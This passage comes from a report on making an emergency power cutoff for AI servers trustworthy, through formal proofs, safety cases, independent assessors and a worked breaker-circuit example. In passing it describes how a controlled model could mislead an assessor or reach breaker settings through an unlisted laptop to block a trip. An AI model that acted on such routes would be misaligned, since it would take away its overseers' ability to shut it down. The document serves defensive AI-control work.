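Such proofs are rare because they take so much work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that the original seL4 verification took about 20 person-years and more than 100,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of C. Heiser notes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so a stop program with a specification half as long as seL4's might take a quarter of the work.

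AI is lowering this cost. In an earlier experiment, the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash completed only 38% of the proofs for a file system. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation* and *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) combine newer language models with a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, and test them on seL4. By April 2026, ten AI agents working without human help had written a compression program, lean-zip, and verified the parts that compress and decompress data. They proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always restores the original.

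A developer can check a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, even if that AI is the one the channel is meant to stop. Even when a proof is hard to find, checking it is mechanical. A small program called a kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier steps by a fixed set of rules, and rejects any step that doesn't, whether the error is accidental or deliberate. The developer has to trust the kernel, but not the AI or the search software it used.

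The kernel has to be small enough for people to examine. De Moura (2025), chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, points out that users can also export a proof to external checkers written in several programming languages, or write their own. An assessor could run two checkers that the controlled model had no part in writing. A false proof would then pass only if both had flaws that let it through.

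A proof checker can't determine whether a theorem states the right property. For example, an AI could correctly prove that the breaker opens on command whenever the model has issued no commands. That might look like a statement of independence, but it leaves out the cases that matter, in which the model has issued commands. People who understand the channel therefore have to read the specification and the list of assumptions. For seL4, the simplest specification is about 3,000 lines long, far shorter than the proof.

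Specifications sometimes contain errors. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), one side of a public dispute, describes three bugs in a verified cryptography library from the company Cryspen. Two were in the mathematical specification, and one was in a proof that the documentation called complete. Proof assistants let users assume a step without proving it, so an assessor should also check that no such gaps remain.

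An attacker would next look for flaws outside the verified code, as a test of the compression program shows. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation so that an AI agent wouldn't know the code was verified, then had the agent search for flaws. In about 105.8 million automated runs, the agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs rely on. It also found a way to crash an unverified part of the program.

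By the rule of three, 105.8 million clean runs would put the chance of a memory error below about three in 100 million per run. But this bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who wouldn't choose inputs the way the search did. The theorem covers every input of the permitted size, if the runtime works as the proof assumes.

### Safety cases and who checks them

A safety case breaks a main claim into smaller claims and links each one to its evidence and assumptions. Readers can then challenge a particular step instead of judging the test reports as a whole.

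A safety case can also merely confirm what its writers already believe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the hazard, partly because those involved assumed that a plane with decades of service was already safe. To guard against this, an AI developer could pay a separate team to argue that the stop channel will fail, and publish the team's objections with the safety case.

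The general safety standard IEC 61508 sets a minimum level of independence for assessors. That level depends on the system's highest safety integrity level (SIL), according to *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from the industrial controls maker Yokogawa. SIL 1 requires a person independent of the work, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organization, and SIL 4 an independent organization. Where there are two options, novel or complex designs require the stricter one. An AI stop channel is a novel design, so a developer aiming for SIL 3 should probably use an independent organization.

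That organization doesn't always have to be another company. Omron, another controls maker, cites a note in the standard that lets a company use its own skilled unit if the unit's management and resources are separate from the development team's. In a small company, even an "independent person" may have to come from outside. Outside assessors have a conflict of interest, because the company they assess usually pays them. Intertek (2026), for example, sells assessments for SIL 3 and above.

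The standard's levels describe how independent the assessor is from the people who built the system. That is enough in an ordinary plant, where the equipment can't influence the assessor. But an AI model could mislead an assessor who used it to read code, search logs or draft the report, even an outside verifier of the kind California has proposed. The assessor should work without the controlled model and disclose any other AI tools used.

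### An example for one breaker circuit

Suppose a developer wants to show that pressing a button will cut the power to one hall of servers, whatever the model has done. The hall has two supply routes, each with a breaker held closed by current through the button. A short safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pressing the button opens both breakers | 300 clean trips at full load, which put the failure rate below 1% | Real emergencies resemble the tests |
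| 2. With both breakers open, nothing else powers the racks | A search for rack batteries, and power meters that read zero after a trip | Nobody has added a battery since |
| 3. No listed device can keep the breakers closed or close them again | Tracing of every wire, and locks that a person must remove by hand | The wiring has not changed since |
| 4. The inventory lists every path from the model to the breakers (weakest claim) | Inventories by two separate teams, and a failed attempt to defeat the trip | The teams did not overlook the same path |

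Claim 4 is the weakest because its evidence consists of searches that found nothing more. The other claims also depend on it. For example, if technicians adjust the breakers' electronic settings from a laptop that neither team listed, a model that can reach the laptop might prevent a trip even though the wiring is exactly as drawn.

Comparing the two inventories gives a rough estimate of how many dependencies both teams missed. Suppose the first team lists 20 dependencies, the second lists 18, and 15 appear on both lists. The first team found 15 of the second team's 18, or 83%, so its own 20 are probably about 83% of the total, which would be 24. The teams have found 23 between them, so about one is missing. The true number may be higher, because both teams are likely to miss a well-hidden dependency.

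Using simpler breakers with no electronic settings would strengthen claim 4 more than a third inventory, because it removes possible paths instead of searching for them. Where the developer can't simplify the design, it needs several kinds of evidence that miss different things:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and fault tree | Which combinations of listed events would block a stop | Anything nobody listed |
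| Physical inspection | Which wires and devices are present on the day | Hidden behavior in software or chips, and later changes |
| Live trip tests | An upper limit on the failure rate under test conditions | Interference that begins only in a real emergency |
| Adversarial testing | That a path exists, if the testers find one | Paths beyond the testers' skill, time or access |
| Formal proof | That no sequence of actions affects the channel as formally described | False assumptions, a wrong specification, and anything outside the description |
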